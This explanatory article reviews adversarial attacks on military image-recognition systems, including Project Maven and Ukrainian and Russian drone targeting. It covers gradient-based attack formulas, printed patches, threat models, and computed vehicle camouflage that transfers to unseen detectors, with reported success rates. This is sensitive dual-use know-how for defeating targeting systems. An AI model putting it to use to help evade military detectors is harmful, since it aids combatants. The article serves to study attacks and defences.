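# Whether laboratory adversarial attacks matter on real battlefields

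## Adversarial attacks and the military systems they might be used against

An adversarial attack is an input or object designed, usually by computation, to make a machine-learning model err. The best-known cases involve images. A researcher takes a photograph that a model labels correctly and changes it too slightly for a person to notice, and the model then mislabels it. Armed forces now use image-recognition models to search reconnaissance footage and to steer drones, so an enemy might try something similar against them. Researchers and defence analysts disagree about whether an enemy could do this outside a laboratory, and about whether anyone would bother when smoke, netting, jamming, decoys and ordinary paint are already available.

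The dispute is about attacks on a model already in use, which researchers call evasion attacks. Tampering with a model's training data is a separate problem.

### How an attack is computed

An image classifier is a mathematical function that takes pixel values and returns a score for each possible label. Its scores depend on many adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a developer measures the classifier's error with a loss function $J(\theta, x, y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $x$ for the image and $y$ for the correct label, and repeatedly adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss. An attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image to increase the loss.

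The attacker starts by choosing an objective. Any wrong label may do (an untargeted attack), or the attacker may want a particular one, such as "bus" for a tank (a targeted attack). Next comes the gradient of the cost with respect to the input, which is a list with one number per pixel giving how fast the cost rises as that pixel brightens. The attacker then moves every pixel slightly in whichever direction raises the cost. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, put the whole procedure for an untargeted attack in one line, the fast gradient sign method:

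$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, and $\epsilon$ sets how much each pixel changes. An $\epsilon$ of 0.007 changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, gave to a photograph. A change of 0.007 is about the smallest difference in brightness that an 8-bit image can record.

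A linear model shows how such small changes add up. Suppose a model reports a vehicle whenever its score, $w^\top x + b$, is above zero. The image has 10,000 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, and every weight in $w$ is either 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02 and brightens each pixel that has a negative weight by 0.02. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, but all 10,000 together lower it by 2. An image that scored +1 now scores −1, which on the usual logistic curve lowers the probability of a vehicle from 73% to 27%. In general, changing each of $n$ pixels by $\epsilon$ in this way shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of the weights. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels even if the change to each pixel stays the same.

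Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect, because the effects of the individual pixel changes mostly cancel out. In the example above, shifting each pixel by 0.02 in a random direction typically moves the score by about 0.02, a hundredth as much as the computed pattern does. Goodfellow and colleagues found the same gap when they tried to train models to resist attack. On images of handwritten digits, a model trained on computed attacks misclassified 17.9% of attacked images, while models trained on random noise misclassified 86% to 90%.

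Deep networks are not linear, and it is doubtful how far this explanation applies to them. Tests in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicted the assumption that a network behaves linearly near an image. The method still works on deep networks. Later versions take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used between 100 and 10,000 steps in a study of nine recently published defences, and broke six completely and a seventh partly.

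Most of these experiments limit the attacker to norm-bounded perturbations, which are changes to an image whose size, by a chosen mathematical measure, stays below a fixed limit. One common measure is the largest change to any single pixel, which Athalye and colleagues often capped at 0.031, or 8 brightness levels out of 256. The cap makes results comparable and serves as a proxy for changes a person would not notice, though critics object that an enemy in war has no reason to respect it.

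### From pixels to printed patterns

The attacks described so far involve editing an image file. Soldiers underneath a drone cannot edit its camera feed, so they can only change the scene it films. The usual proposal is an adversarial patch, which is a printed or painted pattern computed to mislead a model and placed on or near an object.

Computing a patch differs from computing a pixel attack in two respects. The attacker can change each pixel as much as a printer allows, but only within one area. The pattern also has to work from different viewpoints, so attackers use a technique called expectation over transformation. At each step, the computer applies a random sample of angles, distances and lighting conditions to the pattern, computes the gradient for each, and adjusts the pattern using the average. The resulting pattern works fairly well across the whole sample, whereas one computed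 for a single view may fail as soon as the camera moves. It is not guaranteed to work in conditions that the sample left out, which may well include mud or a fold in the cloth.

Printed attacks have fooled models in research settings. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes glasses frames with a printed pattern that let the wearer evade a face-recognition system or pass for somebody else, and black and white stickers that made a classifier misread road signs.

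Those attacks targeted systems that decide what a picture shows. Military users more often need a detector, a model that finds objects in an image, draws a box around each and names its class. Vassilev and colleagues explain that a detector is harder to fool because it considers many overlapping boxes of different sizes, and a pattern that spoils one may leave a neighbouring box that still fits the vehicle well. Distortions from viewing distance, angle, light and the camera add to the difficulty.

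The detector is one part of a perception pipeline, which runs from the sensor through detection, tracking and sensor fusion (merging data from several sensors) to a human or automatic decision. An error in one video frame may not affect that decision if the tracker carries the target over from the previous frame.

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack causes the intended error. Studies define the error and the baseline differently, and the baseline can matter a good deal. The Ukrainian defence ministry says its Avengers software detects 70% of the enemy equipment visible in drone and camera video. The software therefore already misses 30%, and a patch's effect should be measured as the increase over that rate.

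### What the attacker knows

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Two studies can both report that an attack "works" but use very different threat models, most often because they make different assumptions about what the attacker knows.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the target model, including its parameters, and can compute the gradient directly. Vassilev and colleagues call this a very strong assumption and say that researchers make it mainly to test systems against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the parameters but can sometimes send inputs to the model and use its outputs to work out which changes help. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to do this. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. For instance, the attacker may know the model's architecture but not its parameters.

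An enemy can seldom run a thousand test images through the other side's targeting software, so the test condition closest to war is often the no-query attack, a black-box attack in which the attacker can never submit inputs to the target and see its outputs. The attacker must instead build the attack on a surrogate model, a substitute that the attacker controls, and hope for transfer, meaning that an attack built on one model also succeeds against a different one. Transfer does happen, and one explanation is that models trained for the same task divide up images in similar ways.

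An attacker may be in a better position than "no-query" suggests, for two reasons. First, developers rarely train a vision model from scratch. They usually adapt a large pretrained part, the backbone, to their own task, and many backbones are public. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* reports that the software behind much of Ukraine's visual AI relies heavily on open-source products such as the detector YOLOv8, which Russian engineers can also download. Second, drones crash, and the other side can recover their software. After a Russian drone killed three people in 2026, Ukrainian investigators recovered its onboard computer with the object-recognition software unencrypted and readable, according to Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*. Anyone who recovers a model's parameters this way can mount a white-box attack on it for as long as the other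 side keeps flying that version.

### Where armed forces use machine vision

The oldest large programme is the Pentagon's Project Maven, which began in 2017 because analysts had far more drone video and satellite imagery than they could look at. The software was in operational use by early 2018. It has since split into two toolkits: the Maven Smart System, for sharing military data of all kinds, and NGA Maven, which the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency runs for imagery and video. NGA Maven finds objects in images and points analysts to unusual activity in near real time, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. The agency's director said it had 20,000 active users across all the US services and combatant commands in May 2025 (Breaking Defense, *AI 'unchained'*, 2025).

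Ukraine does similar work with Avengers, which analyses the video streams in the army's DELTA combat system and detects a piece of equipment in 2.2 seconds. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reports this speed in *Smart weapons*, along with a training set of 5 million labelled battlefield frames, to which the ministry keeps adding.

On drones, computer vision is used mainly to beat jamming. A small first-person-view (FPV) attack drone sends video to a pilot, who steers it by radio, and radio noise near the target can cut that link in the last seconds of flight. With "last-mile targeting", the pilot selects an object on the screen while the picture is still good, and the drone keeps heading for it after the link fails. The publication Trench Art reports that the feature reached short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and medium-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. Ukrainian firms sell it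 as add-on software that fits many airframes, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Ukraine's defence ministry counts more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision in use against enemy targets and wants the technology on every front-line drone.

How an attack could defeat such a drone depends on how its target lock works. Simple versions track a patch of pixels that the pilot has marked. They do not classify the object, so a pattern that makes a detector label a truck as a bus would not protect the truck. They also lose targets that drive into shadow or under trees. Newer modules recognise the object itself, which helps with shadows. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes one for about $70, told the Kyiv Independent that in one brigade's preliminary results the share of drones hitting their targets rose from 20%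 to 80%. This recognition relies on a trained network, the type of system that adversarial patches exploit.

Long-range drones can navigate without GPS by comparing rivers, roads and terrain with stored satellite pictures. On the final approach, software searches the live video for military equipment, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). Russia has comparable weapons. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons, describes drones and missiles that lock on automatically and continue after losing their operator. It adds that American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already navigating by matching pictures of the ground in the 1980s.

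### Where a human still checks

Analysts normally check NGA Maven's output before anyone acts on it, but some of it reaches readers without passing through an analyst. In June 2025 NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said the agency was circulating intelligence products made with "no human hands", each labelled to show which steps a machine performed. Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* reports that he also said a human may still need to double-check products used for targeting, warning and safety of navigation.

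A human check also catches false alarms better than missed vehicles. An analyst can review a false alarm and dismiss it, but a missed vehicle produces no alert, so the analyst finds it only by looking at the same footage independently. People also act on what the software flags. During the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven flagged a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike on it. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, identifies the people inside as three farm labourers on their way home, two of whom died. The US military rejected the survivor's claim.

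Ukraine's defence ministry says that a human operator makes the final decision on a drone's target. With last-mile targeting, the operator makes that decision before the link fails, and nobody monitors the drone afterwards. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, calls the present state "task-level autonomy", meaning tracking, terminal guidance and locking on by vision. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, likewise judged in September 2026 that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield. Some individual weapons may already be more autonomous. By Katola's account, the Russian drone whose software investigators could read had selected its own target, and Ukrainian intelligence reports Russian drones and cruise missiles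 that can search for targets and choose among them.

### The two positions

People who take the threat seriously point to how widely these systems have spread and how little supervision some of them have. Many types of drone may use the same software module, so a pattern that defeats it on one could defeat it on all of them. The models it was built from may be public, wrecked drones are available to study, and no operator can correct a mistake once the radio link is lost. Some also cite the striped paint that has appeared on Russian trucks. In *Understanding Adversarial AI* (2025), an essay for The Forge, a site of Australia's defence department, Shaza Arif makes the general case that such attacks could misdirect strikes, cause friendly fire and corrupt the picture commanders assemble from several sensors, and that armed groups could use them as well as states. Arif bases this case on the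 nature of the attacks and reports no tests. The essay recommends keeping humans in the loop, but concedes that this gives up some of the speed that made armies want AI.

Sceptics accept the laboratory results but doubt that they carry over to the battlefield. An enemy usually lacks the current model and cannot query it, and the attack must still work when it is dirty, moving and far from the camera. Machine vision also fails in the field when nobody is attacking it. In a Ukrainian test described by the Kyiv Independent, light rain blurred a drone's camera and sent it off course for some 20 minutes. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites footage of a Russian Lancet drone that locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment into a pile of debris. The rain is an example of an out-of-distribution input, which is one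 unlike the model's training data, whether or not anyone designed it to mislead. Soldiers can produce such inputs deliberately with smoke, nets or paint. These cost little, require no knowledge of the model, and also hide a vehicle from human observers, which a patch computed against one detector may not do.

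## The theoretical argument over what an attacker can do

Some laboratory attacks adjust every pixel of an image by a tiny amount, which someone hiding a truck cannot do. Researchers disagree about what these attacks imply for real systems, and about how much knowledge the attacker should have in a test.

### The norm-bounded threat model

In the standard test, the attacker receives a photograph $x$ with the correct label $y$ and may add any set of pixel changes $\delta$ whose size stays within a limit $\epsilon$. The attacker looks for the change that raises the model's loss the most:

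$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The norm $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the size of the change. Setting $p = \infty$ gives the per-pixel cap described earlier, while $p = 2$ gives the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Some researchers also use "$p = 0$", which counts the altered pixels. The fast gradient sign method tries to find the maximum loss for $p = \infty$ in one step. Printed patches usually exceed the per-pixel cap. A sticker that turns black pixels white changes them by 1, about 32 times the common cap of 0.031.

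Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built the attacker's problem into training:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the images the model will meet. The attacker solves the inner problem, and the developer picks the parameters $\theta$ that leave the attacker with the poorest result. This formulation is appealing because a loss that stays small under the worst allowed change would guarantee that no allowed attack works, including attacks not yet invented. In practice, the inner maximum is too hard to compute exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it with many-step gradient attacks. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the best model from Mądry and colleagues labelled 46%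 of images correctly under their strongest white-box attack, and 64% under attacks transferred from other models.

The limit makes results comparable and easy to score. If $\epsilon$ is small enough, a picture of a truck still shows a truck after the change, so a computer can score thousands of attacked images without a person labelling each one. A search for the worst case can also find rare failures that random testing would miss. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault.

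There is also a logical argument for the test as a lower bound on the damage a less restricted attacker could do. If one attacker can make every image that another can, and more, the first attacker's best attack must be at least as damaging. So a model that fails against small changes should also fail against an attacker with no size limit. Carlini and colleagues call the small-change threat model "highly limited", but think that a model which fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. They don't claim that a model which passes will withstand realistic attacks, and it may still be easy to fool in other ways.

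This argument works for an attacker who edits image files, but it is weaker for one who paints a vehicle. A tank crew can cover the whole side of a vehicle in stripes, which the laboratory limit on the size of changes would forbid, but it can't make one chosen pixel in an enemy drone's video 3% brighter. The two attackers have few options in common, so the best result one can achieve doesn't set an upper or lower bound on the other's. Failure under tiny changes is a reason to suspect that a model has other weaknesses, but someone still has to test for them.

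Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the small-change problem as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to harder ones. But Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe it as still largely unsolved, and *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026), a study of models that control robots, calls attacks with a cap on how much each pixel can change "the field-standard threat model".

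### The case against the standard rules

The best-known critique, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), came from inside the field. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues found the same rules in more than fifty papers on defences, many of which cited security as their motive. They asked whether any real attacker would be bound by those rules, and sorted attackers by how much freedom they have. Their examples are all civilian, but the categories apply fairly easily to war. The last column of the table below adds a battlefield parallel to each.

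| What the attacker must respect | Civilian example | Battlefield parallel |
|---|---|---|
| The result must look identical to a given original | No compelling case found | An intruder altering video that analysts also watch |
| The content of a given original must survive | A pirated boxing match, cropped so that copyright software misses it | A truck already in service, repainted so that a detector misses it |
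| The input must look genuine to a person | A disguise that has to pass both cameras and guards | A dummy tank |
| The input must carry a certain content or function | Spam or malicious software | Any covering that lets the vehicle drive and fight |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition | Clutter that sets off false alarms |

The standard rules most closely match the first row, the only one for which Gilmer and colleagues could find no convincing real case. Even that match is poor, because norms are a bad measure of what people notice. A viewer would hardly notice a photograph shifted sideways by one pixel, but for most images the shift is a large change in any of these norms.

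They also object that such attacks take needless effort. Many papers justify their work with the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars ignore it. The attacker could instead knock the sign over or put a bag on it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light, from any angle and against any new model. Sceptics make the same argument for using smoke and nets on the battlefield.

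Gilmer and colleagues also tested what happens when the attacker ignores the limit on the size of changes. They took the handwritten-digit model of Mądry and colleagues, then the best defence under the standard rules, and changed only background pixels, leaving each digit legible. The model got every attacked image wrong. An attacker with no access to the model's parameters or training data could also cause an error by drawing a straight line across the digit at a random angle, which took a median of six tries. Digits are a very simple case, so these results don't show that a painted line would hide a tank. They do show that a model that resists small changes can still fail when the attacker makes a large one.

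In the simplest attack in the paper, the attacker submits unaltered images and waits for the model to make a mistake. A vehicle facing software that misses 30% of visible equipment gets a similar advantage without doing anything. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote both the critique and the original toy problem, disagreed with his colleagues about how much weight such errors deserve. In his view, the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against many models. In war, a crew cannot know in advance whether its truck will be among the 30%, or whether the software will detect it in the next frame. A pattern that caused the same miss every time would be much more useful than an equal number of random misses.

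### When a pattern must also fool people

Whether a battlefield pattern needs to be subtle depends on whether a person sees it before the software does. In last-mile targeting, a pilot finds the truck and software tracks it for the last few seconds, so bright stripes that confuse the tracker may already have helped the pilot. The stripes can be as bright as the crew likes against a drone that searches for its own targets. They can also be bright if people see footage only after software has flagged it, since a successful pattern prevents the flag.

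When a person is also watching, an attacker has good reason to choose something that fools both the person and the machine. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that an impostor at a checkpoint with a face-recognition camera and a human guard would prefer a good prosthetic disguise to printed glasses that fool only the camera. Camouflage netting has the same advantage over an adversarial patch. There are therefore few situations in which a soldier needs a change too small to see, since a visible pattern is good enough when no person is watching and an ordinary disguise is usually better when someone is.

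An attacker can still have reasons to make an attack hard to notice. For *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six election security experts voted on how much noise an attack could contain before people would notice it, so at least some researchers now see a practical use for invisibility. Gilmer and colleagues themselves accept that a less noticeable attack is easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone detects it. In war, that extra time could be valuable, because an enemy who notices strange stripes can photograph them and add them to the training data.

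The order of moves also matters. If the attacker commits to a pattern first, the defender can collect examples of it and train a new model, which gives the defender a large advantage. If the defender commits first, the attacker can design the pattern around the model's weaknesses. Paint stays on a truck for weeks, while software can change in an afternoon if a new version is ready, so the advantage depends on how often the defender actually updates the model.

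### An enemy who can reach the pixels

An enemy who broke into the network that carries drone video could alter pixels as the laboratory attacker does, but would have better options than small changes. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) point out that anyone who can alter the pixels reaching a model can replace the whole image. They base their argument on security tests of deployed systems with millions of users, to which they had full access. Carlini and colleagues add that an attacker with no restrictions might change the model's parameters or cause errors elsewhere in the data processing.

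An intruder in a military video system could, for example, replay yesterday's footage of an empty road, or leave the video alone and use it to learn where the drones are. Subtle pixel changes to the live video would still have one advantage, since analysts might take longer to notice them than a replay. But the underlying problem is the break-in, and a model that resists small changes would do little to solve it.

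### How much knowledge to grant the attacker

Gilmer and colleagues mostly object to the limits on what the attacker can change, while Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, object to how much access the attacker is assumed to have. They argue that the field judges attacks leniently and defences harshly. Researchers proposing an attack may assume full knowledge of the model or unlimited queries without explaining how anyone would obtain them, but a defended model must withstand all such attacks, including future ones, without help from passwords, query limits or monitoring. They counted 21 attack papers and four defence papers on evasion at two large security conferences in 2023. That count fits their argument, though it would look much the same if good defences were simply hard to build.

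Eykholt and colleagues' main example is a published attack on software that looks for improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who somehow has the full detection model. In the version where the attacker knows only part of the access logs, they still need about 24,700 entries from a single week. A physician who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140 in that time. Technical staff might have the necessary access, but they could bypass the detector. Eykholt and colleagues conclude that an attacker with this much access is usually a sign of a larger security failure.

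One experiment measured how conspicuous an attacker's preparations are. A black-box attack on a hardened image classifier needed about 72 queries on average, many of them nearly identical. A monitor that compared each new image with the previous 50 caught the attacker before the attack succeeded in 87 of 100 runs. Attackers who mixed in enough harmless images nearly always escaped, so the monitor mainly delayed them. It would not delay an enemy who tests patterns on a captured drone, because nobody is monitoring that copy. An enemy without a copy has a harder time than the experiment suggests, because the only way to query the real system may be to drive a painted truck under it, and the truck could be destroyed if the pattern fails.

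The reply to this critique relies on Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Athalye and colleagues apply it to machine learning, arguing that any compelling threat model should at least assume that the attacker knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can query the model. They also see no point in assuming that the attacker has little computing power, since a defence that only slows an attack from one second to ten does not make the model more robust.

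Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep some secrets, as long as they are easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract them by querying the system. A cryptographic key usually meets both conditions. The parameters of a drone's vision model are a much worse secret, because replacing them means training a new model and installing it on every drone. An enemy can also recover them from a wreck without querying the model, just as Ukrainian investigators recovered the unencrypted Russian software.

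*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) used nine transfer attacks on 181 models to test the value of keeping one fact secret, whether the developer had hardened the model against attack. Guessing correctly helped the attacker a good deal. In one of the more effective attacks on CIFAR-10, a hardened surrogate raised the error rate of hardened targets by 17 percentage points, compared with 3 for an ordinary surrogate. But when Fenaux and colleagues modelled the choice as a game, revealing the secret gained the attacker about one point at most, probably because a sensible developer usually hardens the model anyway, so the attacker can guess. The experiment did not test the value of hiding the model's parameters, which is probably much greater.

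Fenaux and colleagues consider white-box attacks unrealistic against most real systems because owners closely guard their models' parameters. That assumption is reasonable for a company's server, but less so for a drone that the enemy can capture.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the purpose of a test is clear. A developer who wants to know whether a defence works should assume a well-informed enemy, because the model may stay in service after the enemy has captured a copy. An analyst who wants to know how often attacks will happen needs information that full-knowledge tests don't provide, including how likely the enemy is to know that much about the model, what resources the attack takes, and what else the enemy could do with them.

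### An unrealistic limit and a small danger

The mathematical limit can be unrealistic without the danger being small, though people often treat these as the same claim. Gilmer and colleagues argue that the limit is unrealistic, but their digit experiment is, if anything, evidence against the danger being small. Al-Maliki, Qayyum and colleagues (2023) come closer to arguing that the danger is small in *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good*. They say that attacks have not seriously threatened complex systems outside the laboratory, and suggest that if so they "might not matter". That claim is about the record so far and does not follow from any flaw in the standard rules.

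Those rules misrepresent what soldiers can do in two opposite ways. They let the attacker control every pixel, which makes an attack look easier than it is, but they also keep each change tiny, which makes it look harder. Researchers cannot determine from theory which error is larger. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that success rates under different threat models are not directly comparable, so there is no discount that would convert a laboratory success rate into a battlefield one. Estimating the battlefield rate requires printing the pattern and filming it.

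The danger to machine vision could also be large even if computed patterns are a minor part of it, because a drone that misses a truck has failed just as badly whether the cause was a net or a computed patch. Evtimov and colleagues found that unsophisticated attacks were more probable than computed ones and just as hard to stop.

The distinction matters most when an army decides what to fix, because hardening a model against small changes has a price. In the tests by Eykholt and colleagues, hardening cut a classifier's accuracy on ordinary images from 93.1% to 82.6%, and raised its accuracy under a white-box attack from 2.3% to 51.6%. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of the images come from such an attacker and that all errors are equally costly. Hardening then reduces the total number of errors only if

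$$q \times 49.3 > (1-q) \times 10.5$$

which means that $q$ must be above about 18%. The threshold will be different for other models, and a missed tank may cost more than a false alarm. But an army that rarely faces this kind of attack could easily lose more targets by hardening its drones than by leaving them alone. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes training models to cope with natural variation instead, such as changes in lighting and weather, which a drone will meet whether or not anyone is trying to fool it.

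## Computer experiments on models the attacker has never seen

Researchers imitate an enemy who can neither query a drone's vision model nor read its parameters by computing an attack on one set of models and testing it on different ones. Reported success rates range from an average of 7% in one large experiment to about 80% in another. The rates probably differ because the experiments varied in how similar the models were and how much of the image the attacker could change.

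### How a transfer attack works

The attacker first collects surrogates, which are often ready-trained detectors from public libraries. To see how a trial pattern would look on the vehicle from many directions, the attacker uses a program called a differentiable renderer to draw a 3D model of the vehicle with the pattern on its surface, then pastes the result into scenes from a driving simulator. "Differentiable" means that the attacker can calculate how a change at any point of the pattern alters the picture, and so how it alters each surrogate's output. The computer adjusts the pattern, draws the vehicle from new viewpoints and repeats. The attacker then prints the pattern and uses it against the real target without having tested it there.

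With $N$ surrogates, the attacker looks for the pattern $T$ that solves

$$\min_T \; \mathbb{E}_v\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, L_i\big(D_i(R(T,v))\big)\right] + \lambda \, S(T)$$

Here $v$ is a viewpoint with its lighting, $R(T,v)$ is the rendered picture, and $D_i$ is one of the surrogates. The formula does not include the target model. The loss $L_i$ falls as the surrogate's confidence that a vehicle is present drops, and the weight $w_i$ sets how much that surrogate counts. The last term penalises abrupt colour changes between neighbouring points, because a distant camera would blur them.

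The surrogates' gradients often conflict. Following one may darken a door while following another brightens it, so adding them together achieves little. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduce the conflict by dividing the pattern into small squares and realigning the gradients within each square. They also give more weight to surrogates that still detect the vehicle. Realigning the gradients square by square, instead of across the whole surface at once, raised the success rate against one group of unseen detectors from 71% to 82%.

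### Why different models make the same mistakes

For a small change, the chance of transfer depends on the angle between two gradients. Suppose the attacker moves an image a distance $r$ along the surrogate's gradient $g_s$. If the target's gradient is $g_t$, the target's loss rises by approximately

$$r \, \|g_t\| \cos(g_s, g_t)$$

At a cosine of 1, the attack works as well as one that uses the target's own gradient, and at a cosine of 0 it does nothing. Even a small cosine can be useful. Random noise in the earlier 10,000-pixel example corresponds to a cosine of about 0.01, so a surrogate with a cosine of 0.1 would give the attacker about ten times the effect of random noise.

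Liu and colleagues found some support for this account. They built one pattern on Swin-T, a transformer (a network that compares parts of an image with one another), and another on YOLOv3, a convolutional detector (one that scans an image with small filters). The Swin-T pattern transferred better to other convolutional networks, even though YOLOv3 is itself convolutional. Swin-T's gradients were also closer to those of the convolutional networks in the test than YOLOv3's were.

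Two models' gradients might align because the models learned the same cues from the same data, or because they share components. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, tried to separate these causes. They trained 60 classifiers to tell genuine pictures of faces from manipulated ones, one for each combination of six backbones, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. They then attacked each classifier with small pixel changes computed on each of the others. They used AutoAttack, a standard test suite, and a second attack that averaged over small rotations and shifts, as patch designers do. The table shows the increase in attack success, in percentage points, when the surrogate and target shared a feature and the other measured features stayed fixed.

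| Shared feature | AutoAttack | Attack averaged over rotations and shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Same backbone design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Same kind of pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Same training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Both convolutional or both transformers | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All four features helped, but their ranking by how much they helped depended on the attack, so neither cause alone explains transfer. The mechanism can only be inferred, because Mamede and colleagues did not measure the gradients themselves.

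Attacks transferred poorly between most pairs of models. Both attacks fooled the model they were computed on more than 99% of the time, but averaged over all the other surrogates, they fooled a given target only 7% of the time with AutoAttack and 20% with the other attack. The rate rose to 64% when the researchers counted an image as fooled if any attack from a pool of surrogates worked on it, even though they excluded surrogates with the target's backbone or its full training data. That figure is an upper bound, since an attacker would need feedback from the target to know which attack to pick for each image. A developer who tests against only one surrogate could therefore underestimate the risk, but a crew with one coat of paint and no feedback cannot count on a 64% success rate.

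An attacker can make success more likely by choosing a better surrogate. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared 36 network designs and found that attacks transferred much better when they were built on surrogates trained to resist attacks than on ordinary ones. A plausible reason is that a hardened model relies less on features peculiar to itself, so a change that fools it must disrupt features that other models also use.

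### Camouflage computed for vehicles

Vehicle camouflage has transferred far better than the attacks on face classifiers. In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) computed a pattern for an electric Audi using one surrogate, YOLOv3, and 20,000 simulated images. They tested it on YOLOv3 and on five detectors they had not used to make it. The scores below are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many vehicles a detector finds with how many of its boxes are wrong. The middle column of scores is for DAS, an earlier computed pattern.

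| Detector | Role in the test | Ordinary paint | DAS pattern (2021) | New pattern (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Attacked directly | 90.2 | 86.8 | 2.2 |
| DETR | Unseen | 97.6 | 83.9 | 6.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | Unseen | 95.7 | 85.8 | 14.6 |
| YOLOX | Unseen | 95.3 | 88.6 | 22.7 |
| Mask R-CNN | Unseen | 97.7 | 87.5 | 28.1 |
| PVT | Unseen | 90.4 | 79.6 | 28.3 |

The average score of the five unseen detectors fell from 95 to 20. Most of the improvement over earlier patterns came from better optimisation. Liang and colleagues spread each gradient to nearby points on the car's surface that the renderer had skipped, and removed conflicts between gradients from different viewpoints. These steps use no information about the unseen detectors, but together they cut Faster R-CNN's score from 41 to 15.

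However, all six detectors were trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, and Mamede and colleagues' results suggest that shared training data can help an attack considerably. The tests at different distances and in different weather used only YOLOv3, so they don't show whether the attack transfers between detectors in fog or rain. The longest distance was 15 metres, by which point an attack drone has nearly reached its target. From 60° above the horizontal, YOLOv3 scored only 45 on the car in ordinary paint, so it would often have missed the car from that angle without any attack. Liang and colleagues also photographed printed patterns on 1:24 scale models. The attack was weaker there than in the simulator, especially from low angles, where the uncovered tyres made the car easier to detect.

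Liu and colleagues used four surrogate detectors and viewed the vehicle from up to 40 metres away. They picked detectors whose gradients differed most, so that each would add different information. A pair of closely related detectors, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, made much poorer surrogates than mixed pairs did, and adding a fifth detector to the chosen four helped little. They counted an attack as successful when the detector's confidence in the vehicle fell below 50%.

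| Models tested | Simulator | 1:18 scale model |
|---|---|---|
| The four surrogates | 76.8% | 65.7% |
| Unseen convolutional detectors | 82.1% | 72.8% |
| Unseen transformer detectors | 80.0% | 70.6% |

In the scale-model trials, the researchers covered a factory-made model car with printed film and photographed it from various angles and distances. The attack's success rate fell by about 10 percentage points, which they attribute mainly to differences between the simulated scenes and the real ones.

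The pattern worked better on unseen detectors than on the surrogates, but the two groups contain different detectors, and some are harder to fool than others. In a separate test with two surrogates, average precision fell from 94 to 41 for Swin-T, a surrogate, and from 90 to 22 for the unseen Cascade R-CNN. A fair measure of what the attacker loses by not knowing the target would compare attacks on the same detector with and without that knowledge.

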